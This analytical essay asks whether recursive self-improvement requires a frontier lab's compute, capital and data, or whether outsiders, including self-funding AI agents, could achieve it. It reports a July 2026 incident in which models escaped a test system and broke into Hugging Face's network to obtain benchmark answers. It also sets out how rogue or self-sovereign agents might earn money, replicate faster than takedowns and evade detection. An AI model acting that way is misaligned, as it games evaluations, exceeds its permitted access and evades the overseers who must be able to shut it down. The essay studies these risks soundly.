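# Could recursive self-improvement happen outside a frontier lab? Compute, capital and an AI that funds its own training

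## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system then does the next round better. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea from Good through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, to the companies that now build AI. One of those companies, Anthropic, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without human help, but that the trend leads there "given enough compute", and possibly sooner than most institutions are ready for.

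The disagreement starts with Anthropic's condition. Some people hold that only frontier labs have enough compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI. Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable models, and they have billions of dollars' worth of computing power. On this view, an outsider might make an improvement or two but could not keep the process going. An outsider here is any person, group or AI that tries to build better AI without a frontier lab's resources.

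Much of the case for overseeing AI through its largest developers assumes that only they could set off recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs", which is few enough for governments to watch. Similarly, in the possible pause in AI development that Anthropic has discussed, several well-resourced labs in several countries would stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Those checks would already be hard because, as Anthropic points out, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. If outsiders could also set off self-improvement, an agreement among the labs would not prevent it from happening elsewhere, and regulators would have to consider cloud customers, downloaded models and AI agents with money to spend.

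### How a model is made, and what each stage consumes

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Whoever has the weights can run and retrain the model, and anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes a very large amount of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and act. It takes less compute but a lot of skilled labour, although machine-generated training data is reducing the labour needed. Recent capability gains have come increasingly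 from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which is one reason to doubt that pretraining alone determines how capable a model is.

Developers also build a scaffold of tools, memory and instructions around the model, which lets it work through a long task as an agent. They can change the scaffold without retraining the model. Running the finished model is called inference, and each run uses compute.

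Two units of compute matter here. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Large training runs in 2026 use more than 10^24 of them, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists a run of about 5 × 10^26 as the largest known. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, the usual unit of rental. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the one into the other, and into dollars:

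cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, and they assume 15 to 35% for pretraining. The chip in their estimates peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP per second. If it runs at 25% utilisation and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

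That is the price of one run that works the first time. Developers spend most of their money earlier, on smaller experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. An outsider who had to discover everything afresh would therefore spend perhaps four to ten times the price of the final run. Much of that extra spending might be avoidable for outsiders who could learn what works from published papers or from the behaviour of a leader's model. If followers save money this way, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

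Distillation is a well-known shortcut in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is cheap, but it needs a stronger model to copy, so distillation alone cannot put a developer ahead of the leader.

Compute for research and development is the largest expense at all three companies in Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. It made up about 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's and 59% of Z.ai's. Anthropic spent another 28% on inference, and both Anthropic figures are based on press reports. An outsider with no customers would avoid most of the inference cost but would also lack the revenue from serving customers.

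### Four things called self-improvement

Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for projects that differ enormously in cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a good test for all of them: the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. A single gain, however large, therefore does not qualify. The "self" can be one program rewriting its own code or an arrangement of AI agents, people and machines.

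**Changing the scaffold** is the cheapest form of self-improvement, because it leaves the weights alone. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposed changes to another agent's code. The system ran each new version on a set of AI research tasks under a fixed budget, and kept it only if it beat the best version so far on data the agent had not seen. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat an agent that the company behind the study, Weco AI, had developed over two years. Both agents ran on commercial models from Anthropic and Google, with no new language model trained, so the costs were usage fees and the machines for running test code.

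It is less clear that the process was recursive. Weco's human-built agent did all the editing over the eight days. When the researchers had one of the improved agents do the editing instead, it scored 0.780 on their scale against the human-built agent's 0.782, averaged over three runs each. They called the result inconclusive and further runs prohibitively expensive. Even in a relatively low-cost experiment, testing whether improved agents are better at making further improvements strained a funded company's budget.

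**Retraining existing weights.** *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small open-weight model, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. Renting the chip cost at most about $30 per attempt. In March 2026, the best agent raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2, compared with 51.1 for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. By November, the agents in *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0 on the same test. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could aim at one benchmark at a time while the developers' versions have to be good at many things. The setup is also not recursive, because a large model trains a small one rather than itself.

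In two papers from November 2026, a model modifies itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights edits them directly, with no training run, and becomes 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it has not seen. Its accuracy keeps rising over eight sessions. In one family of models, the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the edited model writes the next edit. These loops are real and take little compute, but they improve problem solving, which is some way from skill at AI research.

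**Pretraining a successor.** The system has to train new weights from scratch, which takes the chips and months of an ordinary pretraining run. The nearest public example covers only part of this job. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as savings on real training runs. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark expected a model to train its successor from end to end within a year or two. He thought this would happen first with a non-frontier model, since frontier models cost far more and depend on many people's work.

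A system that ran the whole research programme would choose the questions, design the experiments, judge the results and use them in the next model. Anthropic has tried this on a single project. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

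Many outsiders could find $18,000 for one project, but a research programme takes a great many such projects, plus large runs to show which results hold at scale. Only the frontier labs are known to run a programme like this at the frontier. Salvaggio reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models recently improved as much in one year as they would earlier have done in two, with AI assistance responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. He is sceptical about how far this generalises, because the tests behind it have answers that a computer can check. In another study he cites, agents worked on research questions from papers not yet published. They handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed.

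That objection bears on all four undertakings, since each needs a dependable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, nearly all of which describe improving a system against a fixed outside measure while people audit the outcome. Systems that also revise the measure are rare. Self-training works where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where they are not. An outsider can get a checker for code almost free, but someone has to pay for a training run to learn whether a new training method works at scale.

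### Two kinds of outsider

A human-run group has a legal identity, a bank account and staff, and it can raise capital and rent chips in its own name. Clark mentions two start-ups that aim to automate AI research, Mirendil and Recursive Superintelligence. Recursive Superintelligence has $500 million in new funding, so it is an outsider only by comparison with a frontier lab. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute in 2024.

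An AI acting on its own starts with none of these things. It would need income, a way to pay, sellers willing to deal with it and machines that nobody switches off. It would also need a copy of its own weights, because an agent that reaches its model through a company's paid service stops working when the company closes the account. A know-your-customer check, in which a seller verifies a buyer's identity, is routine for a start-up but could be a serious barrier for an AI. Such an AI might be a rogue agent, which acts against the wishes of those responsible for it. It might equally be a self-sovereign agent, which pays for its own operation and does not depend on any one human or host. Its makers may have set up a self-sovereign agent on purpose.

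Evidence about start-ups is therefore only partly relevant, because a small company that trains a good model cheaply shows what the model costs but not whether an AI could pay for it.

### The argument

The claim that self-improvement needs a frontier lab comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sustained self-improvement needs very large amounts of compute, money and data.
2. Those resources are concentrated in the frontier labs.
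3. An AI acting on its own could not acquire them unaided.
4. Therefore self-improvement will not take off anywhere else.

For human-run groups, the conclusion rests almost entirely on premises 1 and 2, because a group that raised enough money would have become a frontier lab. Premise 3 extends the conclusion to an AI acting on its own. One rival view is that an AI could get what it needs, which contradicts premise 3. Another is that recursive self-improvement requires far less than premise 1 states.

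Some forms of self-improvement, such as scaffold changes and light retraining, are plainly cheap, so Premise 1 has to mean that these run out of gains unless large experiments and new pretraining runs follow. The direct test is how much compute a round of improvement takes. That depends partly on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. If labour can easily replace compute, a large staff of AI researchers could make do with few chips. The cost of training a capable model outside the largest labs is another test of the premise, measured in dollars.

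Premise 2 is weaker than it sounds. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. So plenty of chips exist outside the labs, and many can be rented. An outsider lacks a very large number of chips working together, and how much that matters depends on whether scattered computers can train a model.

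Premise 3 raises the practical questions of whether an AI agent could obtain enough money, and whether it could turn that money into computers and keep them. An agent might do all of this and still pose little threat to the labs' lead. If the labs improve faster than the agent does, it falls further behind with every round. It also may not try to improve itself at all.

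## The case that self-improvement needs a frontier lab

Most of the people whose arguments support this position were writing about frontier labs. They asked whether AI could speed up its own development inside a company that already has the chips, and concluded that something would hold it back even there. Defenders of the position infer that whatever slows the richest developers must stop everyone else.

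Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, has remarked that automated AI research looks like "compute in a trench coat". In other words, an AI researcher is mostly computing power. It needs chips to run, more chips to try out its ideas, and far more to test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one. A lab that replaces its staff with AI therefore shifts much of its spending from wages to compute. Talent is the one resource in which a small group could sometimes match a large one, but once developers can rent research talent by the GPU-hour, those with the most compute will also have the most talent.

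The research organisation Forethought, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calls the need for compute to run experiments the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very fast without new chips. Researchers often cannot tell in advance which change to a model will help, so they have to run tests, and a thousand extra researchers with no extra chips would spend most of their time waiting to run them. Forethought doubts that this wait would matter until late in the process, because it thinks labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in other fields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, have tried to measure this substitution at four labs.

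In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. It told investors that its ability to train and improve frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. So a company that is trying to bring about recursive self-improvement, and has well over $100 billion in hand, still treats a shortage of compute as a serious risk. However, the prospectus is weak evidence about the minimum compute that self-improvement requires, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic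 also needs compute to serve customers and stay ahead of competitors.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, breaks recursive self-improvement into three assumptions in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026): the loop is closed, so that models produce further models; each round brings a bigger gain than the last; and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building models, and in March 2026 he expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks friction undermines all three assumptions, so that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He draws on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that the more a science of intelligence advances, the harder the next advance becomes.

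AI agents do well at narrow research, where the goal is to improve a single number, such as a model's average error on test data. But a better number does not always make a more useful model, and the best human researchers have a different skill, getting many ideas to work together at scale. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. AutoML, an earlier attempt to let algorithms choose a model's design, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

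He also predicted that scores on PostTrainBench would soon stop meaning much. They have risen fast since then, and the test lets agents aim at one benchmark at a time, which is the weakness he describes. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models also fits his account, since the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If small tests with one score are this unreliable, developers have to check their results on large models, which outsiders can seldom afford.

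**Too many agents.** Lambert imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers and thinks it would be nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers gain more from 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

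speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel, and n is the number of workers. If p is 90%, ten agents finish a project 5.3 times faster than one agent, and 10,000 agents finish it just under 10 times faster. The 10% that can't be done in parallel sets the limit. Lambert expects it to consist of the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. An AI that managed other agents might replace the human manager, though he thinks it too would soon run out of useful tasks. More chips can shorten many experiments, so an outsider with plenty of agents and few chips would reach the limit sooner than a lab.

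AI companies have to raise capital, turn new compute into revenue and pay for research at the same time, so people will keep arguing over which projects get the chips. Lambert does not think this slows progress much, because today's automated improvements are local and use less than $1 million of resources a day. He mentions it mainly for readers who fear a sudden loss of control. He thinks billions of dollars' worth of research compute are "unlikely to be totally isolated for end-to-end experimentation of AI models", meaning that a lab probably wouldn't leave an AI to run the whole research programme on that many chips.

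This last point is a prediction about managers, and competition could prove it wrong. Some of what has happened since March is also faster than Lambert's straight line suggests. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a further amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected of future models rather than what current ones had done. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled also suggests faster progress. But one doubling is compatible with a loop that loses efficiency as it goes, and it would take several more to show that Lambert is wrong.

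He argues against a take-off anywhere, including in the labs. His argument counts against outsiders in particular only where friction gets worse as resources shrink. That seems true of large experiments but not of politics, since an AI acting alone, though it has no budget, has no budget committee to persuade.

### What the labs spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. He estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's compute spending that quarter at $9.863 billion, or about $107 million a day, more than a hundred times the daily cost of the local improvements that Lambert describes. Compute spending equaled 58% of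 Anthropic's revenue that quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If the share was the same at Anthropic, final training runs cost a little over $400 million in those six months, while experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models cost at least $4 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio is two years old and comes from another company. But it explains why news of a cheap training run does not impress people who think self-improvement needs a frontier lab, since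 they think the expensive part is finding out what to run.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI now expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, according to reporting by The Information cited in Long Yue's *IPO前的军备竞赛* ("The arms race before the IPO").

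Anthropic has signed commitments of a similar size, about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and expects to incur about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, 2026). The investment site AdValorem reports in *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) that about $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated, and that about $69.8 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026, nearly twice the current annual rate of spending.

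These amounts are what it costs to compete at the frontier, where each lab has to outspend its rivals, and a round of self-improvement may not need as much. An outsider with no customers and no rivals to beat might manage on a small fraction. Those who think self-improvement needs a frontier lab reply that the labs have every reason to economise. If a hundredth of the compute were enough for research, they argue, at least one lab would surely have noticed and saved the money.

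### How far behind everyone else is

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, although Epoch AI says the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years. The size of single sites is better evidence of concentration. Since SpaceX's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months.

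Even a large national industry has trouble keeping up with that pace. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. If the record has doubled steadily, the Chinese site would have roughly matched it 27 months earlier, in 2024, when Colossus 1 opened. An outsider in the same position would still have the compute of an earlier frontier, but it would need to triple its capacity every year just to stay two years behind.

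Well-funded start-ups spend far less on compute than frontier labs. Reflection AI, an American company that builds open-weight models, has reportedly committed $150 million a month for compute. Anthropic's compute bill averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, about 22 times as much, and it pays $1.25 billion a month under a single contract with SpaceX.

The labs can also borrow on a scale that others cannot. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, another Epoch AI analysis, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier. Anthropic's suppliers help finance what it buys from them because they expect its customers to cover the cost eventually. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

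### The data premise

Text from the web is no longer enough to train a leading model. Developers now pay programmers, doctors, lawyers and mathematicians to write hard questions, good answers and marking criteria. They also buy or build training tasks, often called environments, where a model practises in a simulated office or on a faulty program, for example, and software checks whether it succeeded. And they record what customers ask for, which answers they accept and where they correct the model.

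Specialist suppliers sell expert work and training tasks to anyone who can pay. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in Transformer, reports that over two years AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. They spend far more on compute, and by some guesses around 20% of a lab's compute goes to generating data, which would add billions more at each company. Usage data is harder to buy, because a developer needs a popular product to collect it.

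The most useful records for self-improvement may be those of AI research itself, showing which experiments a team tried, what failed, and why it chose the next one. Published papers leave most of this out. The labs have it in their own code, logs and internal discussions, and every project they give to an agent adds to it. An outsider could build up such a record only by doing the research, which would mean paying for the compute to run it.

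Forethought disputes how much a shortage of data matters. It concedes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* that every new way of building AI starts without examples to learn from. But it argues that this lengthens each step by roughly the same amount, so the steps can still get faster. It expects the shortage to slow the early stages but not stop the process. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". That may well be true of companies with billions to spend, but a slow start is more dangerous for an outsider, who could run out of money before the steps get faster.

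Data is still the weakest part of the case because it is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets much of the benefit of the data its developer paid for, and distillation passes on more of it. The data argument therefore applies most strongly to an outsider trying to get ahead of the labs.

### An AI with no name and no credit

The arguments so far apply to any outsider, human or AI, but the case is stronger for an AI acting on its own, because frontier compute is sold through long contracts between companies that can sue one another. Anthropic's agreements last for up to 20 years. A supplier that reserves chips for a customer, or lends it the money to buy them, wants audited accounts, revenue and someone to hold responsible if the payments stop. An AI has no legal identity, so it can't sign such a contract, and nobody would have a reason to extend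 it credit.

It would therefore have to buy at short notice and pay in advance, which is expensive. Even Anthropic paid for $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Supply is a problem too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and Anthropic warns that they could put their own needs first. If one of their largest customers worries about this, an anonymous buyer could expect even lower priority.

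The lack of staff is probably a smaller obstacle. A capable AI could run more copies of itself to write code and manage experiments, and a cloud company's employees maintain the machines it rents out. But Anthropic says it spent years building the software that divides its work among different chips and suppliers. An AI would also have nobody to meet a supplier, appear in person at a bank or answer for a disputed payment.

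Large payments also attract attention. One percent of Anthropic's compute bill is more than $1 million a day, and a new customer who spent that much with no company behind it would face questions from banks and sellers, including know-your-customer checks. Defenders of this view argue that any sum large enough to buy a useful amount of compute would also be large enough to lead to discovery.

The argument holds only if no amount of spending is both large enough to be useful and ordinary enough to avoid attention. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million at the rental prices used earlier, and many ordinary companies spend that much on cloud services. The argument therefore depends on the claim that such runs are too small to sustain self-improvement. It also assumes that the AI has no help. A willing person or a registered company could supply the identity, the signature and perhaps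 the credit, and the AI would then face much the same limits as a start-up.

### What would refute it

Defenders of the claim that self-improvement needs a frontier lab would have to define "frontier lab" in advance. If they could relabel any outsider that succeeded as a frontier lab, no evidence could count against the claim. Reflection AI's reported commitment of $1.8 billion a year might serve as a dividing line, since it is far more than most groups could raise and about a twentieth of what Anthropic spends.

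The clearest refutation would be a developer below that line completing several rounds of improvement, training new weights in each, and showing every time that the new system was better at AI research than the one that built it. Weco AI ran a small test of this kind on its scaffolds, with inconclusive results. Even a clear gain in scaffolds, repeated over several rounds, would weaken the claim that cheap improvements soon run out.

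The labs could also supply evidence against the position. Anthropic's research has sped up while its compute has grown about fourfold a year, so it is unclear from its record how much of the acceleration needed the extra chips. A chip shortage or an agreed pause in buying chips would help separate the two. If a lab's models kept improving at the same pace on a fixed stock of hardware, compute would look much less like the limit. The data premise would fail if a developer with no customers or paid experts trained a model mostly on AI-written tasks and that model matched the labs' models at research.

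The position holds that an AI acting alone could not fund its own training, so a single counterexample would refute it. The agent would have to earn or raise its own money and spend it for months on chips under its control, in amounts that could pay for a training programme, with no person signing for it. If no such case exists yet, that is only weak evidence for the position, because agents that can work for long periods without supervision are still very new.

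## The cases that it could happen elsewhere

Self-improvement might not need a frontier lab, for either of two reasons: an AI could get the money and compute itself, or far less of both could be enough. Evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other. If an agent earned a million dollars, that would show that AIs can raise money, but not that a million dollars is enough for a useful round of improvement. A cheap new training method would help a start-up at once, but an AI that couldn't pay for chips might still be unable to use it. The two possibilities do reinforce each other, because the cheaper training gets, the less money an AI would have to raise.

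### Agents that pay their own way

The fullest account of an AI that acquires its own resources comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define such an agent by four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services with nobody supervising it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it can obtain, manage and spend enough money and compute to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
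- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single company or authority could easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

An agent could gain these properties one at a time, so the paper sets out four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
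| 2. Self-funding | Holds its own money and covers its own costs | Its host switches it off, however rich it is |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies of itself on new machines and carries on through them | Rules and markets change, and its income dries up |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites its strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and reverses the bad ones | No single administrator can |

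An agent reaches the second level when it breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The terms on the right are its costs over the same period: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and redoing work that went wrong. Redoing work could be a large cost for an unreliable agent, because it pays for every attempt but earns only from the successful ones.

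The third level has a persistence condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

For the number of copies to grow, new ones have to start faster than other people shut them down. Even then, a small population can die out by chance. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average and survives for twenty. The population tends to grow, but in the standard model of such processes, a single copy and its descendants still have an even chance of dying out. Starting with ten copies lowers that chance to about one in a thousand, if the shutdowns are independent. They might not be, because copies of one agent share a model, habits and perhaps a way of paying, so one countermeasure could remove many of them together.

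Both conditions are about survival, and neither says anything about training a successor. An agent that exactly breaks even satisfies the first condition and has nothing left over to spend on training. Even at the fourth level, the agent edits its strategies, tools and code, which amounts to changing its scaffold. To pay for new weights, it would have to meet a stricter condition:

(E[R] − C_op) × T ≥ C_train

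Here C_op is the total running cost from the first formula, T is the number of periods over which the agent saves, and C_train is the price of the training. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million. An agent that cleared $1,000 a day would need six years to save that much, and longer if it also had to pay for the experiments that precede a successful run. A hundred copies that each cleared $1,000 a day could save it in 22 days. The saving time therefore depends heavily on whether income grows in proportion to the number of copies.

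It also matters who keeps the surplus. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps what it earns, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer part of its surplus as a tax. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first, because they give the developer a reason to build the agent. Under those arrangements, money that might have paid for training goes to the developer. If the developer spends it on training, the project is a human-run outsider funded by the agent's earnings.

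Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote, in April 2026. Agents completed very few realistic freelance projects, small errors built up over long tasks, and attempts at self-modification sometimes damaged abilities the agent already had. They reply that one narrow line of work or an occasional profitable spell would be enough to sustain an agent. They also argue that controls by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer without eliminating them. These are reasonable arguments that such agents will exist, but they do less to show that one could improve itself, because an agent that gets by on occasional profits and stays small enough to survive a crackdown will struggle to save enough money for a training run.

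### The 2024 debate about rogue AI

Researchers had argued over much of this two years earlier on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss risks from AI. They called the ability autonomous replication and adaptation. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that an AI with this ability in full would be past the point of no return. He argued that if a chip costs $1 an hour and an AI can reliably earn that much, the AI can support itself and its numbers can start to grow exponentially. He expected the growth to level off eventually, but he put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if an AI could also hide and resist being shut down.

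For a large model, $1 an hour is far too low. Another participant roughly estimated that running a model of about 10 terabytes would take 160 high-end chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $320 an hour, or nearly $7,700 a day, although the same chips could run many agents at once.

The most forceful reply to Segerie was that self-replicating AI is "just not a very compelling threat model". A rogue AI would have to live on the fringes of society and constantly evade detection. To stay relevant, it would also have to match the leading labs' pace of improvement with far less compute. If it grew enough to spend large sums, it would have to fool the police and anyone else who monitors such spending. The critic thought a superintelligence could manage this, but not a model of roughly human ability, and was more worried about the millions of models that people would deliberately use for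 sensitive tasks, including AI research.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, defended a narrower claim. He wrote that a rogue AI with money would still have to obtain chips, keep them running and avoid the people looking for it. He thought an AI of about human level might do all three well enough that the world would struggle to shut it down completely, even with a concerted effort. Many chips are in places that nobody tracks, some countries would probably have laxer rules than others, and governments have seldom managed to wipe out hacker networks or insurgencies.

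But Wijk did not claim that rogue AIs could get even 5% of the world's AI chips. He expected their position to get worse over time, as people handled new and better chips with more care. He said it would be surprising if rogue AIs could compete with legitimate actors who had many more GPUs, unless something such as a slowdown or new regulation held the labs back. He and the critic therefore disagreed mainly about whether rogue AIs could survive, and nearly agreed about whether they could keep pace with the labs, which matters more for self-improvement.

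Other participants focused on the exception for a slowdown. If governments and labs agreed to pause because AI had become dangerous, rogue AIs would not join in and might overtake the labs. One participant guessed that a serious attempt at a slowdown would be 20% less likely to work if there were powerful AIs in the wild. The critic answered that a world able to agree on a pause could also agree to cut off rogue AIs' access to compute. The critic thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but fairly easy to stop it from paying for compute, and that the more copies it ran, the easier it would be to detect. The reply was that governments would have to police purchases as small as a single eight-chip server. Such a server is enough for light retraining but would take about 16 years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so the critic may be right about training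 on that scale even if small purchases are impossible to police.

Some participants suggested that a rogue AI would not have to improve itself, because it could steal the labs' progress. One imagined an AI that was good enough at hacking to control more than 90% of the internet. Nobody offered evidence for that figure, and that much control seems out of reach for the roughly human-level AIs that Wijk had in mind. Stolen weights would bring an outsider close to the frontier. But theft, like distillation, only lets an outsider catch up, and the improvement would still be happening in a lab.

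The objection I would expect an economist to make came from a participant who thought ordinary companies would get there first.

A firm that sells the work of AI agents will rent more compute for as long as the agents earn more than the compute costs. Competition between such firms pushes the price of AI work down, or the price of compute up, until the work earns only what the compute costs. A rogue AI selling the same work could then pay to keep itself running, but would have almost nothing left to pay for training. This argument does not apply to an AI that steals, or to one with a skill that no company offers.

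### Inevitable, but expensive to run

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, takes a similar view of what agents would earn, although he considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. His essay *On the Loose* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, begins with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark when they escaped from the test system and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an AI agent system planning and carrying out an attack like this by itself. Ball points out that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. They did not copy their weights or look for somewhere else to run, so they were rogue without being self-sovereign, and someone could have shut them down.

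Ball gives several reasons why this will change. Customers want agents that can work independently for a long time, and the same abilities would help an agent support itself. An agent with almost any long-term goal also has a reason to keep its compute, money and copies. Finally, some people will release such agents deliberately, and Ball has met people, some of them well funded, who told him they intend to. This is his strongest reason, because one such person with a capable open-weight model would be enough.

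Ball finds it reassuring that a large language model, unlike most software, which costs almost nothing to run, needs a lot of computation every time it runs. He calls this the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. He expects agents to compete for online gig work until it pays only enough to cover their running costs, and he thinks many will turn to crime for better margins. He does not know whether there will be a handful of agents or a vast number. An agent that earns only its running costs meets the break-even condition but has no money for training, so his prediction that surviving agents are inevitable does not extend to agents that build their successors.

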